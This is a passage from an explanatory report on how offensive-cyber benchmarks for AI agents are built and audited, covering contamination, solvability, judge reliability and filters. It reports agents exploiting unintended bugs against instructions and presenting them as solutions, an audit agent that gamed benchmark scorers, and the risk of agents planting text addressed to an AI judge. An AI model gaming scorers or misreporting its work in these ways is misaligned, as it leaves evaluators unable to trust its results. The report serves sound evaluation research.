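Models may have memorised past bugs, so the team compared each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones, and GPT-4.1 on 9.7% and 5.6%. The team found no statistically significant difference for any of the four models, and the low scores also suggest that the models weren't reciting answers. But GPT-4.1's lower figure rests on 8 successes in 142 tasks, and a sample that small could easily miss a real effect. The test also can't be repeated on recent models, because CyberGym's newest flaw dates from April 2025 and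 a model whose training data run to the end of that year may have seen all of them.

For its SCONE-bench test, Anthropic avoided this problem by using only attacks reported after the training data cutoff of every model tested. That left 12 smart contracts. Designers who use only recent flaws have few to choose from and must replace them with each new generation of models.

ExploitGym starts where CyberGym stops. The agent gets an input that already sets off the bug and must turn it into an attack that runs code with privileges it should not have. The environment creates a new flag each time, and only that kind of access can reveal it. The 898 tasks come from three domains, each with its own source and filter:

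| Domain | Tasks | Where the bugs came from | What the designers filtered or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (161 projects) | 520 | Mostly CyberGym's collection, plus flaws that people found without fuzzing | Removed script interpreters that already accept system commands; rebuilt every program without sanitizers |
| V8 | 185 | Automated and human reports to the Chromium project | Kept 185 of 403 candidates; disabled convenience functions that would give the flag away |
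| Linux kernel | 193 | Google's kernel exploit contest and its kernel fuzzing service | Cut full exploits down to the triggering input; kept only severe types of bug; merged duplicate reports |

Each of these steps prevents a different kind of bad task. A script interpreter runs whatever commands it receives, so an agent could use one to collect the flag without exploiting anything. The designers removed sanitizers because they stop the program at the first error, before an attack can develop. They used virtual machines (complete simulated computers) for the kernel tasks because a container shares its host's kernel and can't provide a separate one to attack.

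Designers can lose much of their candidate material when they check that each bug can be reproduced. For their V8 tasks, Wang and colleagues considered only reports filed after 2024, when V8's sandbox was on by default, so that switching it on in the test would match real use. They found 403 reports that had both a triggering input and a recorded fix. For each one, they rebuilt V8 as it was before the fix and ran the input. They kept the 185 cases, fewer than half, in which the input demonstrably set off the bug. The remaining cases may lean towards bugs that are easy to reproduce.

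This filter guarantees that a bug can be triggered, but not that anybody could turn it into an attack, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tasks may have no solution. The bugs from the kernel contest do all have at least one known exploit, because the contest only accepted bugs that had been exploited. Among the V8 tasks, models did better on bugs that people had reported than on those found by automated fuzzing, which the paper attributes to people tending to report more serious bugs. A benchmark's average score therefore depends partly on its mix of bug sources.

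Old software is also hard to keep running. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a follow-on with 920 tasks in which the agent has to find, trigger and then repair a flaw, describes flaws from systems as old as Ubuntu 16.04. Today's agents can't run on such old systems without extra work. ExploitBench's designers locked every component they could identify to its version on a given date, so that later rebuilds use the same components. Each environment takes up about 80 gigabytes.

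### Cyber ranges: The Last Ones and AgentCyberRange

Exploiting one program is usually only the first step of an attack. Ranges test the later steps, in which the attacker explores a network, finds passwords and moves from machine to machine. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a range with a single chain of 32 steps through a simulated corporate network. The number of steps completed measures progress even in runs that fail. AISI has not opened the range to the public, and the Fudan paper classes it as a measurement study rather than a benchmark that others can run.

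AgentCyberRange is public, and six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, helped build it. Its network half has 8 ranges with 156 internal machines in total. Each range has 15 to 23 machines spread over 3 to 7 separate networks, and the agent can't reach most of the machines from where it starts. To reach them, it has to take over a machine that connects two networks and work from there. The machines have typical company roles, such as internal wikis and systems that build and release software.

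Only 43 of the 156 machines (about 28%) are part of an attack route. The other 113 are decoys, included because most machines on a real network are of no immediate use to an intruder. It is unclear whether the proportion is similar at real companies, but a range with no decoys would be too easy.

Some of the ranges also include defenses. The designers installed antivirus software on certain machines and set up honeypots, which are fake services meant to catch intruders. Other machines restart occasionally, so an agent that has not arranged a way back in loses its access. In selected ranges, a second AI agent acts as the defender and responds to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. This addresses a common complaint that ranges have no active defender, although how well a simulated defender performs depends on its model and instructions.

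The agent proves it has compromised a machine by leaving a marker file on it. A marker in an ordinary folder shows basic access, and one in the administrator's folder shows full control. This test also has three levels of information. The agent gets only the address of the entry machine, the address and a map of the network, or the map plus specific weaknesses and hints. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's own scaffold, scored 31.7% with the entry address alone and 46.3% with the hints. This fairly modest gain from being told where the weaknesses are suggests that much of the difficulty lies in connecting the steps.

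A public range lets anybody check the machines for mistakes and rerun the test on a new model, which no outsider can do with The Last Ones. It also lets developers train on the ranges, on purpose or by accident. Because there are only eight of these ranges, a model could improve its score by learning a few routes. A public range for comparing models would complement a closed one for important decisions.

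Both tests had a route planned in advance. AISI's later range, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted way in, which makes it more like a live system, though its designers still built the whole network.

### Live systems: FrontierCyber

Irregular built FrontierCyber on real products and planted no vulnerabilities in them. Each challenge has three fixed parts. The environment is the system under attack, such as a particular phone with particular apps. The objective is a security outcome, such as reading the phone's contacts. The configuration sets the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget. The agent can choose its own method of attack, so two models may reach the same objective through different flaws. Some challenges use old product versions with a known vulnerability, and Irregular labels these separately because they measure exploitation but not discovery.

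The main drawback of Irregular's approach is that its tasks have no known solution. If a designer plants a flaw, or picks one with a known exploit, the task's difficulty is roughly known, so a success shows that the model has reached that level and a failure suggests that it has not. Without a known solution, a failure could mean that the model is weak or that the product is secure. Irregular has three partial remedies.

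Irregular rates each challenge as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite before any model attempts it. The rating takes into account the programming language, how closely experts have examined the code, how often people have found flaws in it, how many steps an attack would probably need, and which mitigations it would have to get past. For a phone, Irregular starts from the nearest piece of software it can rate, such as a browser, and multiplies that rating by factors for the entry point, the objective and the phone's settings.

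After the runs, Irregular checks these ratings against how the models did. This is sensible because the ratings are educated guesses, but any rating that changes then depends partly on the models it is supposed to help measure. The check also can't help with challenges that nobody solves. Neither model solved an Elite challenge in Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, and until somebody does, there is no way to tell whether those challenges are extremely hard or impossible. Irregular therefore advises reading results across the whole suite.

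Another remedy is to collect evidence of partial progress. Irregular places markers in the environment that an agent could see only by gaining access it should not have. In one kind of phone challenge, Irregular installs an app with a unique name. A browser has no legitimate way to find out which apps are on the phone, so if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has very likely found a real flaw, even if it never reaches the objective. Experts review cases that need interpretation, and an AI agent helps them read the records.

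The third remedy, for change over time, is a dated snapshot that records the challenges, software versions, objectives and scoring rules in use at a given moment. Even if the software is frozen, a flaw that no one knew about in June may be public by September, and a model tested in September could look it up or have learned about it. Irregular therefore requires the models in a comparison to face the same snapshot at the same time.

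Live targets and planted ones suit different purposes. Live targets test whether a model can discover something new in a product that people use, and a success there is very strong evidence that it can. Known flaws are better for interpreting failure and for measuring change, since the same tasks can be run again next year. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold would probably want both, and should put little weight on a low score from live targets alone.

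### Graded success: ExploitBench

ExploitBench is the clearest example of scoring by stages. Lee and Brumley divided an attack on V8 into 16 flags in five tiers, with T1 the highest. Bugcrowd says V8 was chosen because Chrome and other widely deployed software use it, and because its layers of defences resemble those of other valuable targets. The table shows, for each tier, the number of bugs out of 41 on which each model earned at least one flag over three runs.

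| Tier | What the model has shown | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Its input reaches the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| T4 | Its input sets off the bug | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| T3 | It can control memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| T2 | It learns about, reads or changes memory beyond the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
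| T1 | It redirects the program or runs its own code | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single pass mark at either end of the scale would have hidden most of these differences. If triggering the bug counted as success, Mythos Preview would lead GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 and look only modestly better. If only running one's own code counted, every public model would score zero in this set-up, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would look no better than Haiku 4.5. The tiers also show where models get stuck. Four of the eight public models could trigger bugs but rarely got further, and the other four could control memory inside the sandbox but almost never got out of it. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study that uses ExploitBench, reports the share of runs that reach T2 or T1 separately because public models struggle with that step.

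The tiers have some limitations. T5 is very easy because reaching the faulty code mostly requires reading the fix, which the model is given. Many of the fixes even include a test that triggers the bug. Some V8 bugs make the engine produce wrong code without crashing, so a model that understands such a bug perfectly may still miss flags in T4. The scale also applies only to V8, and a team that wanted the same detail for another product would have to write new checks.

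The public leaderboard reduces all this to an average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that this is the share of flags an agent earns, averaged across its runs. It can also be stated as a number out of 16. According to figures in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 in the main set-up and 9.90 with nudges. The average is typical of almost none of its runs, because the model ran its own code on 18 bugs and earned nothing above T3 on 20 others. A run that earned every flag up to T3 and nothing more would score 9, so the average alone could wrongly suggest that the model usually stops just short of escaping the sandbox.

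The test software sends the nudges automatically, and they contain no technical advice. It prompts the model to submit what it has after 50 turns without a submission, notifies it when three quarters of its turns are gone, and prompts it to continue if it stops early. The Decoder wrongly calls these nudges occasional human hints. The error matters because a model that needed an expert's hints would be less autonomous than one that needed a reminder about the time.

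The nudges raised Mythos Preview's average slightly, and the number of bugs on which it reached T2 rose from 21 to 27. But the number on which it ran its own code fell from 18 to 16. With three runs per bug, a change of two bugs could easily be chance. The Decoder reports 21 bugs at the top tier and attributes them to the nudged runs, but Cheng and colleagues obtained that figure by combining both set-ups.

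### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. CyberGym looked unlikely to saturate soon when it appeared in June 2025. The best result on the full set was 17.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 reached 22.0% with more time to reason, on a random subset of 300 tasks that the team provided because a full run cost about $3,000. When the team counted a task as solved if any of the models it tested had solved it, the total was still only 27.2%.

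These figures are now a historical baseline and don't represent the current state of AI. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was good enough at this kind of work that ExploitGym used it to produce triggering inputs, citing its strong performance on CyberGym. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, so their scores made a large difference in exploit-writing hard to see. The difference was clear on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

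They may not stay useful for long either. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 78% on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview with nudges has 62% on the leaderboard, which uses the average share of flags. LLM Stats describes its measure as the share of challenges in which the model captures the target, so the comparison is tentative. On either reading, ExploitBench scores have much less room to rise than they had in May 2026.

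The highest achievable score may also be below 100%, by an unknown amount, because some CyberGym descriptions may be too poor to work from and some ExploitGym bugs may have no exploit. In the ExploitGym experiments, all the models together solved 239 of the 898 tasks, including runs with extra time. The other 659 are some mix of hard and impossible tasks. If a future model's score leveled off at 60% because it had solved every solvable task, readers might mistake this for a limit of the model.

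Designers can keep a benchmark useful for longer by making its difficulty adjustable. ExploitGym's tasks get much harder with the defences on, and CyberGym's get harder without the description. Neither change requires new bugs. Irregular notes that a saturated suite is still useful for things like comparing smaller models or checking that a new version hasn't lost an ability. But it is a poor tool for finding the limits of the strongest models, and decisions about capability thresholds depend mainly on those limits.

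## Checking that tasks and scoring measure what they claim

An agent may fail an ExploitGym task because it lacks the skill, because the task is broken, or because nobody could turn the bug into an attack. A success can also mislead, because the agent may have remembered a published exploit or reached the flag through a different bug. It makes sense for designers to check first whether the task works, then whether anyone could solve it, whether the model could have already known the answer, and whether the scorer credits only the intended solution.

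ExploitGym is a good case to work through because Wang and colleagues published enough numbers for readers to redo several of the checks themselves.

### Does the task work?

In a working task, a correct exploit produces the flag and nothing else does. Experimental scientists would test this with a positive control, where the effect should appear, and a negative control, where it shouldn't.

Wang and colleagues put a lot of effort into preventing agents from getting the flag without an exploit. They removed the script interpreters and convenience functions that would have given the flag away, ran each target separately from the agent, under an account with few privileges, and stored the flag where that account could not read it. The Linux kernel tasks needed extra care because Linux lets an ordinary process act as administrator inside a restricted compartment without power over the whole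 machine. An agent could become this kind of administrator without exploiting anything, so the designers put the flag where only real control of the kernel would reach it. Each environment also generates its own flag, so a flag the model has seen in an old transcript is useless.

The positive control is harder, because it needs a working exploit. The bugs from Google's kernel contest came with exploits, but most of the other tasks had none. Without one, a faulty environment, such as one where the program that hands over the flag doesn't start, would look the same as a very difficult task. The models' results help a little, because whenever an agent captures a flag, even through the wrong bug, it proves that the environment can release one. Designers could check this before testing models by adding an easily exploited bug to a copy of each environment and using it to capture the flag.

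Strict checks can also remove good tasks. In one V8 task, the input that came with the bug report triggered an internal check in a debugging version of the engine, but caused only a harmless error in the release version, which the agent had to attack. A designer who required visible damage in the release version would have rejected the task. GPT-5.4 turned the bug into a working exploit (with the defences off), so the task was sound, and more informative than most.

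### Can it be solved?

To prove that a task can be solved, designers usually write or collect a reference solution in advance. Cybench has one for every task because human teams had already solved them all. ExploitGym does not, because Wang and colleagues considered exploits too difficult to write for that to be practical. The fraction of ExploitGym's tasks that can be solved is therefore unknown.

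It is at least 27%, since the models in the paper solved 239 of the 898 tasks between them. The best available estimate of the true figure comes from *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a post by an analyst who had studied the benchmark for Epoch AI. The analyst emailed the ExploitGym authors, who put the solvable share at 60 to 70% with the defences off. If s is the solvable share, N the number of tasks and k the number a model solved, its success rate on the solvable tasks is k/(sN). For Claude Mythos Preview:

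- all 898 tasks: 157/898 = 17.5%
- 70% solvable, or about 629 tasks: 157/629 = 25%
- 60% solvable, or about 539 tasks: 157/539 = 29%

GPT-5.5's success rate, based on 120 successes, likewise rises from 13.4% to between 19% and 22%. The ratio between the two models' rates doesn't change, so not knowing what share of the tasks can be solved has little effect on a ranking. It matters more when people read the percentage on its own.

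The right denominator depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what share of bugs of this kind a model can turn into attacks should divide by all the tasks, including those whose bugs are useless to an attacker. Someone who wants to know how close the model is to the best possible performance should divide by the solvable tasks. The model solved 17.5% of all the tasks, but by the paper's estimate, about 30 to 40 percentage points of the remaining 82.5 are tasks that no attacker could have solved.

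The difference now affects how much further scores can rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 42.4% for that model. If OpenAI ran the tasks in their standard form, with the defences off, the maximum is 60 to 70%. Astra then solved between 61 and 71% of what can be solved, and scores can rise by only another 18 to 28 points.

The estimate deserves some caution because the authors gave it in an email, without a published method. It also doesn't apply when the defences are on, because fewer tasks are then solvable. Using it is still much better than assuming that every task has a solution.

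Estimating the share of solvable tasks from the overlap between two models' results gives too low a figure. The method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, and both solved 91 of the same tasks, which gives an estimate of 157 × 120 / 91, or about 207 solvable tasks. But the models in the paper had already solved 239. The estimate is low because the method assumes that all solvable tasks are equally easy, whereas models tend to solve the same easy tasks and miss the same hard ones.

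The models' own judgments about whether a task can be solved are not much help either. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after concluding that the bug could not be exploited. It solved 7 tasks in all, so some of those conclusions were probably wrong. OpenAI later built a test from what it called the "most difficult or impossible" ExploitGym tasks, and Astra solved some of them legitimately. It would be better for experts to study a random sample of the unsolved tasks. They could rarely prove that a task is impossible, but their judgments would at least come with a sample size and a written method.

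The number of tasks is uncertain. The May 2026 preprint gives 898, but *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, written after the July break-in, gives 869. The designers may have removed 29 faulty tasks, or 869 may be an error. If 869 is correct and none of the tasks Mythos Preview solved were removed, its success rate becomes 18.1% of all tasks, or 26 to 30% of the solvable ones.

Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives an ExploitGym score of 25.95%. That matches 233 successes out of 898 tasks, and no whole number of successes out of 869 would produce it. This is weak evidence that the larger set was used, because an average over several attempts could produce almost any percentage. Anyone who quotes an ExploitGym rate should check the current version of the paper and state the number of tasks alongside the rate.

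Benchmarks can change after publication. According to Steel.dev, CVE-Bench, a set of 40 web application vulnerabilities, replaced one of its success criteria in January 2026, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

Unsolvable tasks have another cost, which is that an agent with no honest way to succeed has more reason to cheat.

### Could the model have known the answer?

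A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. The model's score then partly measures memory. The risk of contamination is high in security because people publish fixes and sometimes full exploits.

The lack of reference solutions reduces the risk of memorisation because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a model cannot have memorised an exploit that nobody has written. ExploitGym's two weaknesses, possible memorisation and uncertain solvability, therefore mostly affect different parts of the benchmark. The kernel contest bugs are certain to be solvable because they come with exploits and detailed write-ups, but a model is more likely to have read the answers. Memorisation is much less of a concern for the bugs that automated tools found, though some of them may have no solution.

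According to Steel.dev, CVE-Bench's designers have reference exploits but keep them private. This lets them show that a task is solvable without adding the solution to anyone's training data. It is probably the best arrangement when designers have the resources for it, though outsiders must either trust that the solutions exist or ask to see a few under a confidentiality agreement.

A model can also look up the answer during the test. ExploitGym restricts each agent's network access to what it needs to install ordinary software, partly to prevent this. The judge must also fail any run that merely reproduces a known public exploit, but this rule is hard to enforce if the model has memorized the exploit and doesn't mention it.

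The date a bug was reported is better evidence of whether a model solved a task from memory. The V8 bug that GPT-5.4 exploited was first reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ended, so GPT-5.4 can't have read about it in training. This is only one task, but it shows that memory can't explain every success.

OpenAI made a larger comparison in 2026 using ExploitBench. Astra had scored 100% on that benchmark, and OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new set in the same style from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026.

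| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (bugs reported from 2024 on) | 100.0% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI's set of bugs from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |

Drops of 61 and 73 points are far too large to be chance, even with only 20 bugs (the standard error on 39% is about 11 points). Memorisation and practice on ExploitBench's public environments are both obvious explanations.

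But memorisation isn't the only explanation. The new bugs may be harder, since OpenAI picked serious ones while ExploitBench's came from a tracker of bugs that people had already exploited. V8's defences may also have improved. The scores may also not measure quite the same thing. OpenAI describes the new test in terms of how often the model ran its own code, whereas the ExploitBench leaderboard gives partial credit for earlier stages. The two measures are the same for a perfect score, but Sol's 78.5% could include a lot of partial credit, which would exaggerate its fall.

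To separate these explanations, a tester would have to choose old and new bugs by the same rule and have experts rate their difficulty without knowing the dates. If models still did much worse on the new bugs, memorisation would be the likely cause. The 100% probably overstates how Astra would do on a new V8 bug, but without such a comparison, the share due to memory is unknown.

The relative gap between the models was also larger on the new set. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the old bugs and 7 times Sol's on the new ones. The older test was saturated and hid most of that difference, which is reason enough to make the effort to use recent bugs.

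### A captured flag is necessary but not sufficient

In ExploitGym, an agent must break in through the particular bug it was given and submit a flag. The flag is the same whichever bug the agent uses, so Wang and colleagues count a success only when the agent captures the flag and a judge decides, from the record of the run and the files the agent made, that it used the intended bug.

The two counts differ a lot.

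| Model | Flags | Successes | Successes per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 77.8% |

(The preprint prints 56.7% for GPT-5.5, but 120 divided by 210 is 57.1%.)

Across all seven models, 206 of the 575 flags (36%) came from some other bug. The choice of count also changes the gap between the leading models. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 8% on flags (226 to 210) and by 31% on successes (157 to 120).

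Wang and colleagues read these runs and found that the agent had usually found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. Less often, it abandoned the given bug as a dead end and looked for a new one elsewhere in the program.

The paper gives two reasons for preferring to count only successes that exploit the intended flaw. Real programs contain many flaws, some much easier to exploit than the intended one, and a model's training data may already describe flaws in an old version. If any flaw counted, the difficulty of the tasks would vary in unmeasured ways. The stricter count also shows how dangerous a particular bug is, which defenders often want to know.

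An attacker, however, doesn't care which bug lets them in. An agent that was given one flaw but found and exploited another has arguably shown more ability, because it also had to discover the flaw. The flag count seems at least as relevant for judging what a model could do to a real system, and GPT-5.5 appears much closer to Mythos Preview on that count than in the headline figures. But the flag count can also overstate the ability of a model that remembers old flaws. Neither number is enough by itself, so reports should give both.

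Whether switching bugs broke the rules depends on what the agent was told. According to an extract in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the prompt required the exploit to rely on the given bug for some meaningful step, such as leaking information or writing to memory. Triggering the bug and then breaking in by another route did not count. An agent that switched bugs and presented the result as a solution was ignoring an instruction, but a scorer that checked only flags would not have detected this.

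The same ambiguity affects OpenAI's set of recent V8 bugs. OpenAI reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during that evaluation. This is an alarming sign of capability, but it also means that some of the 39% may reflect bugs that the test did not supply, unless OpenAI's scorer excluded those runs.

### How far can the judge be trusted?

Every success in ExploitGym depends on a judge's ruling, so the judges need testing as much as the tasks do. The benchmark uses two AI judges, OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. Both get the same prompt and material.

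To test them, Wang and colleagues took 59 runs that had captured a flag, spread over the different agents and kinds of software. Two authors separately labelled whether each run's exploit used the intended bug, then settled their disagreements. They dropped one run that neither could decide. Of the remaining 58, they labelled 30 as using the intended bug and 28 as not using it.

The Codex judge agreed with the people on all 58. The Claude judge agreed on 56. Both of its errors were in the same direction, crediting an exploit that had used an unrelated bug:

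| | People: yes | People: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge: yes | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Claude judge: no | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Total | 30 | 28 | 58 |

The paper summarises this with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The observed agreement is 56/58, or 0.966. To find the agreement expected by chance, imagine that the judge and the people each gave their own share of yes and no labels but scattered them at random. They would both say yes with probability (32/58) × (30/58), and both say no with probability (26/58) × (28/58). These add up to 0.502. Kappa is the observed excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess:

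κ = (0.966 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.931

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.931 is very good by the usual standards. But kappa doesn't distinguish between types of error. It would be the same if the judge had wrongly rejected two valid exploits and credited no invalid ones, which would lower a model's score rather than raise it.

In most of the experiments, both judges score every flag as a check on each other's mistakes, and people decide when the judges disagree. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 runs (93.9%), leaving 19 for people to decide. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.7 captured 313 flags in total, which matches the number of runs.

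The other 262 flags, 226 from Mythos Preview and 36 from Opus 4.6, came from experiments that Anthropic ran. Those experiments used only the Claude judge, which had made both errors in the audit. So nearly half of all the flags in the study, including all of the top-scoring model's, were checked by a single judge, with no procedure for catching its mistakes. Opus 4.6 was also judging its own runs.

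The judge's errors could shrink Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 31% to 27%. This estimate assumes that the judge wrongly credits a fraction f of the runs that used another bug, and never rejects a valid run. The 69 Mythos Preview flags it rejected would then be the fraction 1 − f that it caught, and it would have wrongly credited another 69 × f/(1 − f). In the audit, f was 2/28, or 7%, which gives about 5 wrong credits and leaves Mythos Preview with 152 real successes.

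That correction is small, but the estimate of f is very rough. With 2 errors in 28 cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 23%. At the top of that range, the judge would have wrongly credited 21 runs, leaving Mythos Preview with 136 successes. It would still come first, but its lead over GPT-5.5 would be 13%, less than half the published lead.

| Error rate on runs that used another bug | Wrong credits | Real successes | Lead over GPT-5.5 |
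|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 157 | 31% |
| 7% (as in the audit) | 5 | 152 | 27% |
| 23% (top of the interval) | 21 | 136 | 13% |

The Codex judge made no errors in 28 cases, but its true error rate could still be as high as 12%. To bring that limit below 2%, people would have to label more than 180 runs that used the wrong bug and find no errors. ExploitGym produced about 200 such runs, so labelling nearly all of them would be enough. This would take a lot of expert time, but much less than building 898 tasks.

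The 19 disagreements in the main experiments also suggest that the Claude judge had no strong tendency to give credit, because it credited runs that Codex rejected about as often as the reverse. If the judges had disagreed at the same rate on Mythos Preview's runs, people would have reviewed about 14 of them, and their decisions might have changed the count by a few in either direction. But Mythos Preview wrote more ambitious exploits than the other models, which may make its runs harder to judge.

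It is also unclear which criterion the human reviewers applied. Wang and colleagues describe the reviewers' question as whether the exploit reached and triggered the intended vulnerable code. The prompt to the agents also required the bug to contribute something useful to the attack, so an exploit could meet the reviewers' criterion without satisfying the prompt. Wang and colleagues may well have applied the stricter rule. If they didn't, the judges' high agreement shows only that the judges can answer the easier question.

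Removing most of this uncertainty would take little work. The records of the Anthropic-run experiments should still exist, and somebody could run the Codex judge on them without repeating the attacks. People could then settle the disagreements, as they did for the other models.

### Scorers that an agent can fool

ExploitGym's judge can be wrong about a real exploit. Worse, some scorers let an agent get full marks without doing any of the work.

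*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), published in April, describes an audit by Hao Wang, a PhD student at UC Berkeley, with Qiuyang Mang, Alvin Cheung, Koushik Sen and Dawn Song, who also worked on ExploitGym. The team built an agent that attacked the scoring of eight well-known benchmarks without attempting the tasks. It scored 100% on five of them and about 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

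Some of the weaknesses were very simple. According to a summary on the aggregator daily.dev, one benchmark never looked at the content of the answer, so an empty reply earned full marks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, a file of ten lines made every test report a pass. The summary lists seven faults that kept recurring:

- the agent and the scorer share an environment
- the answers come packaged with the tests
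- the scorer runs text from the agent as if it were trusted code
- a judge model reads the agent's text with no protection against instructions hidden in it
- the scorer accepts answers that only loosely match
- the scoring logic contains plain errors
- the scorer believes what the agent's own code reports about itself

The audit shows that no one could have told from the published scores alone whether they were false, though it doesn't show that any of them were. The benchmarks cover programming, web browsing and similar work, so the audit provides no direct evidence about offensive cyber tests. It is still relevant to them, perhaps more than to most tests, because an agent that is good at breaking into software is well equipped to break a scorer, which is also software.

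The Berkeley team attributed the problem to poor isolation. A scorer should run where the agent can't change it and rely on facts the agent can't forge. ExploitGym does fairly well by this standard because its flag is random, exists only in the target's environment, and has to match exactly. This addresses packaged answers and loose matching, and the agent's own claim to have succeeded doesn't affect the score.

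The judge is more exposed to manipulation because it has to read the agent's transcript and files, where the agent could have written text addressed to it. The flag limits the damage, since an agent must capture it before the judge's opinion matters. But only the judge distinguishes intended from unintended exploits, and a misleading transcript could affect that decision. Designers can reduce the risk by having the judge run the exploit itself, for example on a version of the program in which only the given bug has been fixed. If the exploit still works, it can't have depended on that bug. If it fails, it may still have used a different bug, because a fix can also shift things in memory and break an unrelated exploit.

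A scorer can also be too strict. Buntz notes that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the subset of problems it audited, and such tests can reject correct solutions. In a cyber test, this error would make a model look less dangerous than it is. The ExploitGym audit provides little evidence about this error because it covered only runs that had captured a flag. It excluded any run in which an agent built a working exploit but the target crashed before the agent could capture the flag.

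### A checklist

Each sign in the last column is a reason to look more closely at a task or scorer, but several can also appear when nothing is wrong.

| Check | How to carry it out | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is really there | Run the triggering input on the vulnerable and the fixed version | Both versions fail, or neither does |
| The flag is out of reach without an exploit | Run an agent that uses only the program's normal functions | It captures any flag |
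| A real exploit gets the flag | Run a reference exploit, or plant an easy hole in a copy | No agent ever gets this flag, even through another bug |
| The task has a solution | Keep private reference solutions, or have experts study a sample of unsolved tasks | Successive strong models level off and fail the same tasks |
| The model did not know the answer | Compare old bugs with ones newer than the training data, chosen by the same rule | Scores fall sharply on the newer bugs |
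| The scorer credits the intended solution | Publish flags and successes side by side | A wide gap, especially one that differs between models |
| The judge is accurate | Have people label many runs of both kinds, for every model tested | The errors mostly go one way, or cluster on one model |
| All models get the same judging | Record which judge scored which run | One model's successes rest on a single judge |
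| The scorer can't be fooled | Run an agent that attacks the scoring and ignores the tasks | Any score above zero |
| The scorer accepts valid solutions | Read a sample of failed runs that came close | A working exploit with a score of zero |
| The score refers to a known version | Publish the number of tasks and the scoring rules with every result | Sources give different totals for the same benchmark |

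## Running the test so that it shows what the model can do

Even with sound tasks and an accurate scorer, a model can score well below its ability if a filter blocks it, it runs out of time, or it lacks a tool that any attacker would have installed. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods, such as improving the prompts, giving the model access to a command line, keeping the best of several attempts, and having copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such methods helped as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Mistakes in elicitation usually lower the score and so make a model look less dangerous than it is.

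### Filters and refusals

GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym tasks with OpenAI's filters off and none with them on. Wang and colleagues report that the agent used a tool in roughly 12% of the filtered attempts. In those attempts, it made 4.4 valid requests to the model on average and was still studying the target when the filters stopped it.

The 120 measures capability, so it is the figure to use when deciding whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or when estimating what people could do if they got past the filters or had permission to work without them. The zero shows how the filters handle a plain request, because the team used its default prompt and did not disguise what it wanted. Neither figure shows what someone could get from the public product with a jailbreak.

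Turning the filters off doesn't stop a model from refusing, because developers also train models to decline some requests. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. The refusals probably had little effect on GPT-5.4's score, because it solved only 54 of the other 862 tasks (6.3%) and at that rate would have solved about two of the 36. Refusals would matter more if they were common or fell mostly on the easier tasks, so testers should count them separately from other failures.

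Some refusals are hard to count. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters to three other open models. One of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, sometimes described a strategy for a Cybench task without carrying it out. Meta calls these responses "soft refusals" and suggests they may help explain why gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard tasks. The other three models each solved only one hard task (12.5%), so chance could also explain the difference.

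### Models that give up early

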